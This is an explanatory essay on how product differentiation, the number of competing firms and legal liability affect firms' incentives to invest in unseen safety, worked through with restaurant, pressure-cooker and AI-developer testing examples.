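# Product differentiation, competition and the incentive to invest in safety

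## Why a firm pays for safety that customers cannot see

Safety investment is spending on design, testing or monitoring that lowers the chance or size of harm from a product. Customers cannot see much of it, and a firm could save money by doing less. Since the 1970s, economists have asked what stops firms from doing so, and whether competition strengthens or weakens that restraint. The question applies to restaurant kitchens, aircraft maintenance, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Courts and regulators provide part of the restraint, and so does the market. Customers who find out that a product is unsafe buy from other firms, and a firm that expects this may decide that the savings are not worth the lost sales.

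The economist Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which a buyer cannot. A product is an experience good if customers learn its quality or safety only after buying it. But customers often learn nothing about safety even from using a product, because a careless firm may go years without an accident.

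Restaurant hygiene is one example. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County scored every restaurant out of 100, but until January 1998 diners rarely saw the scores, and the inspectors could not issue fines. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie used 127,111 inspections to test whether the wish to keep customers was enough to keep kitchens clean. It was for some restaurants, since about a quarter had hygiene worth an A before diners could see grades. Chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than comparable independents, which fits the theory, because a diner who falls ill at one branch may avoid all of them. Franchisees, who bear only part of that loss, scored slightly lower than chain-owned branches, and the difference disappeared once the county issued letter grades for restaurants' windows.

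The results for the other three quarters of restaurants are sobering. The average score rose from about 77 to about 90 after the grades appeared. A change in the scoring rules may explain some of that rise, but Jin and Leslie had also found earlier a 20% drop in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Location also mattered because, as Jin and Leslie explained, neighbourhoods differ in how many diners come back, which affects whether a restaurant can build a reputation.

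Suppose a noodle bar and a taqueria stand side by side on this street of restaurants and charge the same prices. Diners disagree about which is better, so each has its own followers. Economists call this horizontal differentiation. Two burger stands with nearly identical menus have very little of it. Their substitutability, meaning how readily customers replace one firm's product with another's, is high, so a small price cut or an ugly rumour will move many customers from one to the other.

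Suppose an AI developer could test a new model for either ten weeks or two before release. The product would look the same to customers either way. Developers do face choices of this size. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, relaying a 2025 Financial Times report, says OpenAI's GPT-4 was tested for six months and its later model o3 for only days. Developers sometimes choose to take longer, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

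Customers are badly placed to judge either decision. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. Outside experts struggle too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, described how hard it is to get test results that are informative beyond the test setting. If he cannot tell a well-tested model from a hastily tested one, an office manager choosing a subscription is unlikely to manage it.

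### The reputational condition

If a firm sells only once and customers cannot see how much care it took, the price cannot depend on that care, so extra care only adds to the firm's costs. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, show that without legal liability such a firm takes the least care possible, and that customers expect this and pay accordingly. Liability for harm can restore much of the incentive to take care, and so can repeat business, because the firm then has future sales to lose.

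A firm with a good name earns a profit of π in each period, after paying for safety. If it cuts safety, it saves s now, and customers find out one period later. From then on it earns only its fallback profit, f, which is what it can make once customers know that its product is unsafe. It may still sell at a low price to people who do not mind the risk, or it may close, in which case f is zero. Either way, the firm gains s once and gives up π − f in every later period.

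Money later is worth less than money now. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period, a number between 0 and 1. One unit lost in every later period therefore costs δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The firm keeps investing in safety if

s ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (π − f).

This is the reputational condition. The firm's reputational incentive is the comparison between the future profit at risk and the present saving. Harm to people who neither make nor buy the product affects this incentive only as far as customers react to it.

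Suppose the AI developer releases a model every six months. It earns $50 million per model with a good reputation and $20 million without one, and it would save $30 million by testing for two weeks instead of ten. Let the discount factor δ be 0.8, which is low for half a year because it reflects the risk that the market will have moved on as well as interest. The multiplier is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Getting caught would cost the developer 4 times the $30 million in lost earnings per model, or $120 million. This is more than the $30 million it would save, so it tests for the full ten weeks.

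That apparently comfortable margin depends heavily on customers finding out. If they do so only with some probability in each period, the right-hand side of the condition shrinks in proportion. At a one-in-four chance, the expected loss is $30 million and the developer is indifferent between keeping the testing and cutting it. At one in five, the expected loss is $24 million and the developer cuts the testing.

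Delay has a similar effect. Suppose discovery is certain but slow, and the developer skimps on every model until then. If discovery takes three periods, the savings are worth $73.2 million today and the lost profit $76.8 million, which is barely enough to deter skimping. If it takes four, the savings rise to $88.6 million and the loss falls to $61.4 million, because the developer collects the saving one more time and loses the profit later.

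### Why the price must exceed the cost

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gave this idea its classic form. In its model, customers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them in the next period. Even then, every firm cheats at the ordinary competitive price. Competition has pushed the price of the high-quality product down to its average cost, so an honest firm earns zero profit and has no future profit to lose by cheating.

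A firm will therefore produce honestly only if the price stays above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. Klein and Leffler compared the excess to "protection money" that customers pay to get what the firm promised. A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheating firm collects it too, and on a larger output, but this is a minor obstacle. At an interest rate of 5% per period, some price will be high enough to keep the firm honest unless cheating would let it add more than twenty times its honest output.

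In this model, newcomers do not compete the premium away, because customers will not buy from a firm that promises high quality at a lower price. They know that such a firm would do better by breaking its promise. Rivals instead compete by spending money on signs, fittings and advertising that would be worth little to anyone else, until entry is no longer attractive. This spending works as collateral, which a firm forfeits if it loses its reputation.

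The arrangement also fails if everyone knows which period will be the firm's last. The firm would cheat in that period, so customers would refuse to pay a premium then. The firm would then have no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier period. Uncertainty about the end date is enough to prevent this.

The size of the premium comes from Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Let r be the interest rate per period, so that 1/r is the same number as δ/(1 − δ). Then

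price = cost of the good version + r × (cost of the good version − cost of the minimum version).

If a safe product costs $100 to make, the least safe version that can be sold costs $60 and r is 0.25, the price must be $110. A firm that cuts quality saves $40 on a unit once but gives up $10 a period from then on, which is worth 4 × $10 = $40, so the premium is just large enough to cancel the gain from cutting quality. Shapiro also showed that infrequent purchases, long lags and slow changes of opinion act like a higher r, and he gave safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase. If customers notice a cut only one time in four, the premium in this example rises from $10 to $40.

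The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), adds that the premium pays firms back for building a reputation. In the same example, a newcomer with no reputation can charge only $60 for a product that costs it $100. It loses $40 at first and then earns $10 a period. Over its whole life it makes no extra profit, but once established it still has a valuable name to protect.

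The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised a well-known objection to this. A newcomer could offer a somewhat lower price and quality today while keeping the full premium in its future prices. Customers would be better off switching, the newcomer would still have a reason to keep its promise on quality, and once every firm did this the premium would be gone. Fedele and Tedeschi (2014), in *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, reply that customers who draw conclusions from prices would treat undercutting as a sign that the firm no longer has enough to lose. In their model, firms keep a positive profit despite free entry. But this result requires very attentive customers, who can work out from a price whether a promise is worth keeping and who all desert a firm after one bad report. It seems safer to assume that competition can erode the margin.

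### Costs paid per customer and costs paid once

Some safety costs rise with the number of customers, and others are fixed. In Daughety and Reinganum's example, fitting an airbag adds to the cost of every car, but inventing and testing a reliable airbag costs the same however many cars the firm sells. For drugs, the costs are mostly fixed. Daughety and Reinganum cite an estimate of more than $800 million, in 2000 dollars, to develop a new drug, much of it for testing. AI developers pay both kinds of cost. OpenAI describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage, which are a one-time cost for each model, and monitoring across most of its deployments, which costs more as use grows.

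What happens when a firm gets smaller depends on whether safety is a fixed cost or a cost per customer. If the developer in the earlier example has 10 million customers, the extra eight weeks of testing cost $30 million, either as a fixed sum or as $3 per customer. Before that cost, it makes $8 from each customer if it has a good reputation and $2 if it doesn't. The two kinds of cost are equal at this size, but they differ if the number of customers halves.

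| $ million per period | 10 million customers, either kind of cost | 5 million customers, $3 per customer | 5 million customers, $30 million fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from cutting safety | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Profit with a good name | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Fallback profit | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the future loss (4 × the gap) | 120 | 60 | 0 |

If the cost of safety is per customer, a smaller developer's costs and earnings shrink in proportion, and the condition holds as easily as before. But if the cost is fixed, the smaller developer earns the same with a good reputation as with a bad one, and it could still save the whole $30 million by not paying for safety. In this example the break-even point is 6.25 million customers.

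### Two measures of competition

When people say a market has become more competitive, they may mean that its products have become more alike or that it has more firms. Either can happen without the other. If the taqueria replaces its menu with noodles, it becomes a closer substitute for the noodle bar, but the number of restaurants stays the same. If a Thai café opens across the road instead, there are more restaurants, but the taqueria and the noodle bar are no more alike than before.

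Formal models distinguish how closely products substitute for one another from how many firms compete. Daughety and Reinganum measure closeness by a ratio that runs from 0, where sales of one product have no effect on what customers will pay for another, to 1, where customers treat the products as interchangeable. They can vary the number of firms while holding that ratio fixed. The two can have opposite effects. In *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, Vives (2008) studied what firms spend on lowering their production costs. More firms tended to reduce that spending per firm, while closer substitutes raised it, provided that average demand for each variety did not shrink. The result may not carry over to safety, but it is a good reason to distrust general claims about the effect of "more competition".

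Greater similarity between products or the entry of another firm can change all three terms of the reputational condition. When products become more alike, rivals' prices affect a firm's sales more, so its margin (price minus the cost of serving one more customer) shrinks and its profit with a good name falls. The fallback profit may fall too, since a disgraced firm's customers can buy nearly the same product from a rival. When another firm enters, it takes customers from a firm in good standing and gives a disgraced firm's customers another place to go. In both cases, the saving from cutting safety changes if the cost of safety is per customer and the firm's sales change, but not if the cost is fixed.

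Suppose that either kind of competition lowers the developer's profit with a good name from $50 million to $35 million, and that the saving stays at $30 million. If the fallback profit falls from $20 million to $15 million, the gap between the two profits narrows and the loss from being found out drops from $120 million to $80 million. If the fallback profit falls to zero, the gap widens and the loss grows to $140 million. The developer earns less in both cases, but in the second it has more reason to test than before. Which case applies depends on where customers go when a price or a reputation changes. Spatial models can show where they go by placing products and customers along a line or a circle.

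## What spatial models predict when products become more alike

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described what economists call a spatial model, in which two shops stand at opposite ends of a street and their customers live evenly along it. Each customer pays a shop's price plus the cost of getting there. The street can also represent taste. If a noodle bar is at one end and a taqueria at the other, each diner's position shows how far their ideal dinner is from either menu. A diner near the noodle end will eat tacos only if they are cheap enough to make up for being further from what the diner wants.

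The mismatch cost, t, is what a customer loses per unit of distance between the product they wanted and the one they bought. If the line is one unit long and t is $5, a diner who wanted only noodles and ends up with tacos is $5 worse off. When the taqueria adds noodles to its menu, that diner loses less by eating there, so t falls. A low t therefore means the products are close substitutes. The number of restaurants stays at two, so the model isolates the effect of similarity.

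### How similarity sets the margin

Suppose a meal costs c to make at either restaurant, the noodle bar charges p and the taqueria charges q. For a diner at distance x from the noodle bar, noodles cost p + tx in all and tacos cost q + t(1 − x). The two are equal at

x = 1/2 + (q − p)/(2t).

Everyone closer to the noodle bar than x eats there, so if the total number of diners is 1, x is also the noodle bar's sales. If t is $5, a price cut of $1 brings in another tenth of all diners. If t is $1, the same cut brings in another half.

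The noodle bar wants to make (p − c)x as large as possible. A small price rise earns a little more from each of the x diners who stay, but loses the whole margin, p − c, on those who leave, and 1/(2t) diners leave per dollar. The gain and the loss balance when p − c = 2tx. The taqueria faces the same problem, so the two charge the same price and serve half the diners each. Putting x = 1/2 into the formula gives

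margin = t, profit = t/2.

The restaurants' profits do not depend on the cost of a meal, as long as that cost is the same for both. If both spend another dollar per meal on hygiene, both raise their prices by a dollar and earn what they earned before, so diners pay for safety when every firm supplies it.

### What a scandal costs

Now suppose diners learn that the noodle bar has a dirty kitchen. They value its meals at $4 less than before, and the neglect saves the noodle bar $1 per meal, which it can use to lower its price. Its net disadvantage, D, is then $3. When both restaurants have adjusted their prices, the noodle bar's margin is t − D/3 and the taqueria's is t + D/3. The noodle bar's fallback profit is

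(t − D/3)²/(2t), or zero if t is D/3 or less.

Subtracting this from t/2 gives what the scandal costs the noodle bar in each later period:

D/3 − D²/(18t), or t/2 if t is D/3 or less.

The loss gets smaller as t falls. Both the profit with a good name and the fallback profit shrink as the menus become more alike, but the profit with a good name shrinks at least as fast. When the menus are very different, a disgraced noodle bar keeps its most devoted customers at a lower price and loses nearly D/3. When the menus are nearly the same, it loses all its profit, which was already small.

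The reputational condition compares this loss with the saving from cutting safety. A noodle bar that skimps on safety saves $1 per meal and serves half the diners, so it saves $0.50 per diner in the market. If the discount factor δ is 0.6, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 1.5.

| Mismatch cost t | Profit with a good name | Fallback profit | Loss per period | Value today of all later losses | Saving from skimping |
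|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $2.00 | $1.13 | $0.88 | $1.31 | $0.50 |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $1.13 | $0.50 |
| $1.00 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 | $0.33 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.50 | $0.25 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.38 | $0.50 |

The noodle bar keeps its kitchen clean at t = $1 but not at t = $0.50, with the threshold at two thirds of a dollar. Once t is that low, a worse scandal would not give it more reason to clean, because it already stands to lose all its customers. Only a higher profit margin would increase its potential loss.

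A higher margin is not always enough to keep the kitchen clean, because the loyal customers who protect a firm's profit in good times also limit its losses in bad times. In this example, the loss never exceeds D/3. If D were $1 or less, 1.5 times the loss would be at most $0.50, so no amount of difference between the menus would be enough.

Below the threshold, neither restaurant can credibly promise a clean kitchen, even though one is worth $4 per meal to diners and costs only $1. Diners who understand this expect dirty kitchens, and competition passes the $1 saving on to them through lower prices. They end up $3 per meal worse off than they would be with clean kitchens, while the restaurants still earn t/2 each.

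The numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on three assumptions. One is that the cheating noodle bar keeps its price unchanged. With its lower costs, it would prefer to charge 50 cents less and take some of the taqueria's diners, if it could do so without raising suspicion. That would raise its gain from cheating by $1/(8t), with t in dollars, and raise the threshold from $0.67 to about $0.86. Similarity would then weaken the punishment and also increase the temptation to cheat, because a price cut wins more diners when t is low.

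The example also assumes that the taqueria stays clean. If diners found out that both kitchens were dirty, neither restaurant would be at a disadvantage, and the scandal would cost them nothing. And it assumes that the whole market is covered, meaning that everyone eats at one of the two restaurants rather than cooking at home. Dropping this assumption can change how similarity affects prices.

### More firms on a circle

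Hotelling's line has room for only two firms at its ends. In 1979 the economist Steven Salop used a circle instead, which can hold any number. Let the circle be one unit around, with n restaurants spaced evenly along it and customers everywhere in between. Each restaurant competes with one neighbour on either side. A price rise now loses diners in both directions, 1/t of them per dollar, and each restaurant serves 1/n of the market. The same balancing of gain against loss gives

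margin = t/n, profit = t/n².

Entry lowers profit twice over, since each firm has fewer customers and earns less from each of them.

Suppose a scandal leaves a restaurant with no customers at all. This becomes easier to believe as the circle fills up, because the next restaurant is never far away. If safety costs k per customer, skimping saves k/n once and loses t/n² in every later period. The firm stays safe if

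k ≤ δt/((1 − δ)n).

If safety is instead a fixed cost, F, in every period, it has no effect on the price, so it comes straight out of the firm's profit. An honest firm earns t/n² − F. Skimping saves F once and gives up that profit afterwards, and the condition simplifies to

F ≤ δt/n².

If t is $8 and δ stays at 0.6, firms will keep paying a safety cost of $1 per customer with as many as twelve firms in the market. If the cost is instead fixed at $0.50, which is what a firm with half the market would pay at $1 per customer, they will keep paying it only with three firms or fewer. With four firms on the circle, each earns exactly $0.50 before paying for safety and nothing afterwards, so an honest firm has no profit to protect.

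If products become more alike, so that t halves, the largest per-customer cost and the largest fixed cost that firms will bear both halve. Doubling the number of firms also halves the largest per-customer cost, but it cuts the largest fixed cost to a quarter. Entry therefore does more to discourage safety spending in a market with expensive one-off testing than in one where safety costs rise with sales.

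Still, the circle model is awkward for studying entry, because adding firms also makes neighbouring products more alike. When the number of firms rises from four to eight, the distance between each firm and its nearest rivals falls from a quarter of the circle to an eighth. Some of the damage that appears to come from entry in this model is therefore due to greater similarity between products.

### More firms without more similarity

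*Price and Variety in the Spokes Model* (Chen and Riordan, 2007) represents a market as a bicycle wheel without its rim. The wheel has N spokes, each half a unit long, with a possible product at the outer end of each. Firms make n of these products, and the other spokes are empty. Any route between two products passes through the hub, so they are always one unit apart. A new firm on an empty spoke is therefore as far from each existing firm as they are from each other, and it competes with all of them equally.

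Customers live along the spokes. Each wants only the product on their own spoke or one other, chosen at random. Chen and Riordan made this strong assumption mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, but they suggest that it could describe someone who knows the local brand well and will bother to look up only one alternative.

With two spokes and two firms, the wheel is just Hotelling's line. When customers value the product highly, the margin is

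t × (2N − n − 1)/(n − 1).

If every spoke has a firm, n equals N and each firm earns a margin of t per customer, however many firms there are. If a scandal would again drive away all its customers, a firm stays safe when k ≤ δt/(1 − δ), which does not depend on the number of firms. For a fixed cost, the condition becomes F ≤ δt/n. Entry then still weakens the incentive to stay safe, because each firm has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost, but it does less harm than on the circle.

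The analysis is more complicated if some spokes are empty. Some customers then find only one of their two acceptable products on the market, and they are captive to the firm that makes it. Entry gives some of these captive customers a choice, which pushes prices down when people value the product highly. With ten spokes, a mismatch cost of 1 and a product worth 5 to its buyers, the margin is 3.5 if there are five firms and 1 if there are ten.

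With less valuable products the result can reverse, and more firms can mean higher prices. Suppose the product is worth only 1.5, so that some captive customers find it too poor a match and don't buy. A price cut then reaches twice as far among captive customers as among those with a choice, because a captive customer only has to prefer buying to going without, while a customer with a choice has to be won from a rival product that looks better the closer the customer is to it. Captive customers therefore keep prices down, and as new firms enter and give them a choice, firms have less reason to keep prices low.

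In Chen and Riordan's example with twenty spokes, their formula gives a margin that rises from 0.75 with two firms to 0.85 with fifteen and 1 with twenty. Each firm's profit falls from 0.055 with two firms to a low of 0.046 with sixteen, then rises to 0.050 with twenty. A firm that pays for safety per customer would have more to lose on each sale after new firms enter, so it would have more reason to stay safe.

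This result holds only if the product is worth less than twice the mismatch cost to its buyers, so that many people are close to indifferent about buying it. Most of the products that people worry about in this context do not meet that condition. Still, the result rules out the argument that entry must weaken the incentive to invest in safety because it must lower prices.

Making products more similar can also raise prices, as Chen and Riordan point out in a footnote. Closer substitutes reduce margins only if enough customers have a substitute available. With ten spokes, five firms, a product worth 3 and t = 1, each firm charges 2, the highest price at which its least enthusiastic captive customer will still buy. If t falls to 0.8, that customer minds the mismatch less and the price rises to 2.2. As t falls further, competition for customers with a choice eventually pushes the price back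 down, to 2.1 at t = 0.6 and 1.9 at t = 0.55.

The two kinds of model also give different predictions for crowded markets. On the circle, the margin vanishes as the number of firms grows, and with it any reason to protect a reputation. The margin doesn't vanish on the wheel, where it settles at about 3t for a highly valued product if the number of spokes keeps growing and firms occupy half of them. Even with hundreds of firms in a market, each can therefore earn enough per customer to have a reason to be careful, provided their products remain different and customers consider only a few of them.

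### Where legal liability has to fill the gap

*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) uses the wheel model to study safety directly. In the first of two periods, each firm decides whether to invest in a safer product, which costs more per unit to make in both periods. Either version can hurt customers, but an unsafe product does more damage to someone who uses it carelessly. The law makes the firm pay some fraction of the damage, and the question is how large that fraction should be.

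When products become less differentiated, a firm gains less from keeping its reputation, and the best level of liability goes up. To get a sense of why, suppose the noodle bar and the taqueria on the line are instead two makers of pressure cookers, with the same numbers as before. An unsafe cooker does $4 more expected harm than a safe one, and safety costs $1 per cooker. If the law makes firms pay a share of the harm, the maker of an unsafe cooker can expect to pay that share of $4 in compensation, so skimping on safety saves it that much less.

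At t = $0.67 or more, reputation is enough and the share can be zero. At t = $0.50 the makers need to bear about 6% of the harm, and at t = $0.25 about 16%. As the cookers become identical and the margin disappears, the share approaches 25%, at which point liability cancels the whole $1 saving and reputation no longer matters. (The net disadvantage D stays at $3 throughout. Customers of a disgraced firm bear less of the harm themselves, but the firm's costs rise by the same amount.)

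Chen and Hua argue for making firms pay for only part of the harm, because customers also have to be careful. Someone who will be fully compensated for a burn has less reason to read the instructions or replace a worn seal. Suppose a customer can prevent $1 of expected harm by taking precautions that are 60 cents' worth of trouble. If the firm pays 30% of any harm, the customer bears 70 cents of that dollar and takes the trouble. If the firm pays half, the customer bears only 50 cents and doesn't bother. In this example, any share between 25% and 40% makes both firms and customers careful, however alike the cookers are. The argument for partial liability depends on customers being able to do something about the danger, which is doubtful for diners in a restaurant or passengers on an aircraft.

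The number of firms has a less predictable effect. Chen and Hua find that additional competitors, like closer substitutes, reduce the benefit of keeping a reputation. But they also change what a firm gains by cutting safety, and this gain can rise over some range and fall over another. The best level of liability may therefore rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as firms enter. Liability has to rise if entry reduces the benefit of a reputation faster than it reduces the gain from cutting safety, and can fall if that gain shrinks faster.

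In the abstract of their working paper, *Competition, product safety, and product liability*, Chen and Hua (2015) wrote that more competitors reduce both the benefit of reputation and the cost savings from cutting safety. By 2017 they instead described a "non-monotonic effect on the potential gain", which may include more than the cost saving. On Hotelling's line, for instance, a firm with secretly lower costs could also gain customers by cutting its price. Both versions reach the same conclusion about liability, but the later wording is more reliable. The published article does not support the claim that entry always reduces the temptation to cut safety.

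Customer carelessness is one argument against making liability as high as possible. Chen and Hua (2012) give another in *Ex ante investment, ex post remedies, and product liability*, which considers a firm that can either make its product safer before selling it or fix problems afterwards. Higher liability reassures customers, which increases sales and the return on making the product safe to begin with. But it also encourages more repairs later, which can replace earlier investment. Safety investment may therefore rise with liability up to a point and then fall. The firm in this model prefers full liability, while its customers can be better off with partial liability.

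Reputation is not necessarily a substitute for liability, even in a market where it works. *Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2010) argues that reputation works only if the market punishes firms, which hurts customers as well as firms. Liability reduces these losses. The pressure cooker example shows one way this could happen. If makers bear 6% of the harm, they need a margin of only $0.50 to stay honest, instead of $0.67, so customers get the same safety for less money.

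The case for partial liability weakens further when the victims are not customers. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study partly autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can injure third parties. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society because it discourages them from giving the product too much autonomy. This can hold even if the firm does less research as a result. They regard full liability as impractical for extreme risks of large-scale harm.

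### Sellers who plan to disappear

In the models so far, a firm with a good reputation decides whether to risk it. Some sellers never intend to build one, and instead sell poor products at the price of good ones and leave before word spreads. Vanin (2009), in *Competition, Reputation and Cheating*, asks how such sellers can survive when customers know they exist, and gives souvenir markets for tourists as an example.

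Firms in this model pay a fixed cost to enter, then permanently choose high or low quality, as a clinic does when it hires its staff. They sell in two rounds. Customers learn a product's quality by using it in the first round, and nobody will pay enough to cover the cost of a product they know is low quality, so the fallback profit is zero. Demand is linear and doesn't depend on positions on a street, so the model is not spatial, but it has a parameter for how closely the products substitute for one another, separate from the number of firms.

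An honest firm could prove itself by charging a price low enough to lose money, since only a firm that expects repeat customers could afford to do that. A high price wouldn't work, because a cheat can charge it too. Vanin first considers the case where repeat business is not profitable enough to make up for the initial loss. With eight potential sellers, this means that customers value high quality at less than twice what it adds to the cost. Honest firms and cheats then charge the same opening price, and customers know roughly what share of sellers will cheat them but not which ones. After the first round the cheats leave, and prices rise because the remaining firms are fewer and better.

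When products are closer substitutes, cheats tend to make up a larger share of the firms at the start. Fiercer competition hurts honest firms in both rounds but affects cheats only in the first, and they may even gain from it. Cheats copy the honest firms' price, but because their costs are lower, they would prefer to charge less and sell more, and competition brings the common price closer to the one they prefer. With more cheats, average quality falls, and so does customers' trust. Vanin found this by calculating examples, and describes it as a tendency with occasional exceptions.

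The number of sellers has no such clear effect. When another cheat enters, honesty becomes relatively more profitable because one more seller will disappear before the second round. But cheating becomes more attractive when another honest firm enters, since the second round will be more crowded. These effects work in opposite directions, so average quality may jump either up or down.

Closer substitutes also reduce profits enough to keep some firms out, so the market becomes more concentrated as its products become more alike and its sellers less trustworthy. Fiercer competition between similar products causes the problem, but a regulator who judged competition by counting sellers might well conclude that the market needed more competition.

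Cheating is also more profitable when customers are trusting, because a cheating firm makes sales only in the first round and trusting customers buy more in that round. With very few firms and very trusting customers, every firm would choose low quality, and the customers' trust would be misplaced. The market can reach equilibrium only where the level of trust matches the share of honest firms, so some cheating persists even though nobody is mistaken about how common it is.

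These results change if customers care enough about quality. A companion paper, *Competition, Reputation and Compliance* (Vanin, 2009), shows that honest firms will then accept a loss at first to prove themselves. They start by charging only what the low-quality product costs to make. No cheating firm can make money at that price, and every firm chooses high quality. Shapiro described the same pattern of low opening prices and higher later ones for firms building a reputation.

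But this arrangement is much harder to achieve when products are similar. According to Vanin's formula, if the products are unrelated, quality must be worth 5.8 times its extra cost for the arrangement to work with any number of firms. The measure of substitutability is 0 for unrelated products and has no upper limit. At 10, quality must be worth 15 times its extra cost, and at 100 it must be worth 105 times. As products become more alike, the later profits that should repay the opening loss shrink, so customers must value quality more to keep those profits large enough.

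Similarity does not weaken safety in every model. In *Markets, Torts and Social Inefficiency* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum find that firms selling good substitutes can invest too much in safety, because doing so takes business from their rivals. Vanin mentions an example by Bar-Isaac in which high quality survives when products are very different or very similar, but not in between.

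## How entry can strengthen the incentive before it weakens it

In the circle and spokes examples, a scandal drove away all of a firm's customers, so its fallback profit was zero however many rivals it had. Entry could change only the profit the firm earned with a good reputation, and usually lowered it. But a firm often keeps some customers after a scandal, especially if they have few alternatives. The only restaurant in a small town can survive a bad hygiene report that would close a restaurant on a busy street.

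Suppose a town's only restaurant earns $100,000 a year with a good reputation and would earn $80,000 after a scandal. It has $20,000 a year to lose. If two competitors open and those figures fall to $60,000 and $10,000, it has $50,000 to lose. If ten more open and the figures fall to $15,000 and zero, it has only $15,000 to lose. Entry could therefore strengthen the incentive to be safe before weakening it. Whether the restaurant stays clean also depends on how much it saves by neglecting the kitchen, which changes as it loses diners.

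Two well-known papers from the early 2000s differ on whether competition helps at all. Their results depend on what customers conclude from a low price and on how clearly they can see what a firm has done.

### When rivals compete away the premium

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, asked whether the premium that keeps a firm honest survives when firms can win customers from each other by cutting prices. In her model, firms set prices, customers choose among them, and each firm then decides whether to make a good or a bad version of the product. Everyone learns at the end of the period what each firm did, and a firm that cheated earns nothing from then on. The lowest price that keeps a firm honest is

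price = cost of the good version + (1 − δ)/δ × (largest share ÷ average share) × (cost of the good version − cost of the bad version).

This is Shapiro's formula with one addition, the ratio of the largest market share a firm might win in one period to its average share. With the same costs as before ($100 and $60) and the same interest rate of 25%, a firm with steady sales must still charge $110. If a firm averages a quarter of the market but sometimes gets half, it must charge $120, because it is most tempted to cheat when it has unusually many customers.

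Now suppose four firms with steady sales charge $110 and serve 250,000 customers each. One of them charges $108 for a single period and wins 50,000 customers, who then stay. It earns $2.4 million in that period instead of $2.5 million, but an extra $500,000 in every later period, which is worth $2 million today. Customers have no reason to distrust the offer, because the firm's incentive to stay honest depends on the price it will charge later, which is still $110. Cheating all 300,000 customers would save the firm $12 million, but their future business is worth $12 million too, and Kranton assumes that a firm stays honest when the two are equal.

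Every firm has the same temptation to undercut, so none will hold its price at $110 or anything higher. At any lower price, firms would cheat. Kranton concludes that no stable outcome exists in which firms always make the good version. The argument resembles Stiglitz's objection about newcomers, except that established firms do the undercutting.

The conclusion changes if the new customers leave after the sale. The firm would still save $12 million by cheating 300,000 customers, but it would risk only the $10 million it expects from its usual 250,000. Customers who understood this would ignore the offer, and the price would stay at $110. So price cuts destroy the premium only where they win lasting customers. Customer loyalty makes undercutting worthwhile for rivals, even though such loyalty may seem good for a firm's reputation.

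The result also requires that firms cannot punish each other for cutting prices. If they could, the threat of a price war might hold prices high enough to support quality. Kranton suggests that guilds and professional associations have played this role. Medieval German guilds forbade butchers to mix worm-eaten meat into sausages, and guilds across Europe also limited working hours and the number of apprentices. In the 1970s, engineers in the United States argued that competitive bidding among themselves should be banned because it would lead to unsafe construction. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider safety as a defence of the ban.

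Guilds and engineers had an obvious interest in blaming competition for shoddy work, because limiting competition raised their incomes. Kranton claims only that price-fixing may improve quality as well as doing its familiar harm. Her theorem is also of little help in deciding how many firms a market should have. It compares markets where firms compete for each other's customers with markets where they don't, and two competing firms are enough for the premium to collapse.

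### When customers can leave after one bad result

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about competition. In his model, effort makes a good result more likely but does not guarantee it, and customers see the results but not the effort. Some firms are inept and never make an effort, while others can choose whether to make one.

Under these conditions, a monopolist can't keep working hard forever, because customers eventually trust it too much. Suppose a careful firm gets good results 95% of the time and an inept one 50% of the time. If customers are 90% sure that the monopolist is careful, one bad result lowers their confidence to 47%. But after a long record of success they may be 99.99% sure, and then a bad result lowers their confidence only to 99.9%. They attribute the bad result to luck and keep paying almost the same price. The monopolist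 can therefore stop trying, and customers who foresee this have no reason to trust it in the first place.

Competition solves this problem because customers compare a firm with its rivals instead of judging it on its own. If other firms have spotless records and charge the same price, a customer who loses even a little confidence in a firm has a reason to switch. In the simplest version of Hörner's model, every customer leaves after one bad result, so only firms that have never had one stay in business. Competition thus reduces the fallback profit in the reputational condition to zero, from almost as much as a firm earns with a good name.

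This discipline is costly for careful firms, which also have bad luck. With a 5% chance of failure per period, about half of them would be gone after fourteen periods. It also requires a premium, which in the long run is

premium = cost of effort × interest rate ÷ ((chance of success with effort − chance without) ÷ chance with effort).

If effort costs $40 per unit and the interest rate is 25% per period, the premium is about $21, compared with $10 if results revealed effort perfectly. It rises to $990 for a rare accident that a careful firm avoids 99% of the time and a careless one avoids 98% of the time. Customers would be unlikely to pay that for a product that costs about $100 to make. The mechanism is therefore more convincing for a restaurant's cooking than for its fire safety.

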